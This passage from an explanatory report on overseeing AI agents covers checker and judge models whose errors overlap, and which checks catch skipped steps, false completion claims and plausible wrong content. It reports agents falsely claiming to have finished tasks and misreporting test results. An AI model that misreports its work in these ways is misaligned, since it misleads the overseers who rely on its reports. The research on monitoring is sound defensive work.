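A second model adds less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the radiology study with access controls only, no agent made a serious error on 21 of the 48 cases, while all six made one on three cases. Most cases had two versions, and agents made serious errors in 19% of episodes on average, so a typical agent made one on at most 39% of cases. If the agents' errors had been unrelated, all six would be expected to make one on fewer than one of the 48 cases. Some cases are evidently hard for every model, and a second model is least likely to help with those.

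Ghafouri's six judges also tended to make the same errors. On average, each caught 84% of the planted faults. If their misses had been unrelated, a majority of at least four judges would have caught about 94%, but the majority caught only 87%. On misreported test results, the majority did worse than the average judge. All six judges combined were barely better than the best judge alone at separating faulty runs from correct ones, which Ghafouri attributes to overlapping errors.

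Using a different model as the checker is still a sensible precaution, though the benefit is uncertain. In part of the radiology study, Gemma was both agent and checker. When Sonnet replaced it as checker, Gemma's rate of serious errors fell by 2.1 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a fall of 10.0 points to a rise of 5.9. None of these figures measures how often two models give the same wrong answer. The cockpit experiment described earlier came closer to measuring this, with at least three of four models giving the same wrong reason in four types of emergency.

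### Which errors outside checks catch

Outside checks are most reliable at catching omitted steps, provided that someone has thought of the step in advance. Ghafouri's rules caught every skipped laboratory test, but the benchmark's own grading program accepted all 38 of those runs because it did not check for that step. Similarly, the radiology rules examined what an agent wrote, so none of them could detect a request that the agent had failed to make.

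An agent's false claim that it has finished a task is also easy to catch when a program can compare the claim with the state of the system. A second model that only reads the transcript is a poor substitute for this check. The end of the task is a good time to run it, since 55% of the serious violations in the radiology study occurred when the agent reported that it had finished.

Plausible but wrong content is much harder to catch. Even with both kinds of check, agents made a serious error in 17.4% of the misleading radiology cases. Eminovic and colleagues recommend flagging any statement that conflicts with another source and having a person confirm it before the task closes. This makes the problem easier, because a checker can spot "left" in one letter and "right" in another without knowing which is correct. It requires a second source, though. If the shop owner's agent misreads a tax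 rule, somebody has to work out the tax on a sample order independently to catch the mistake.
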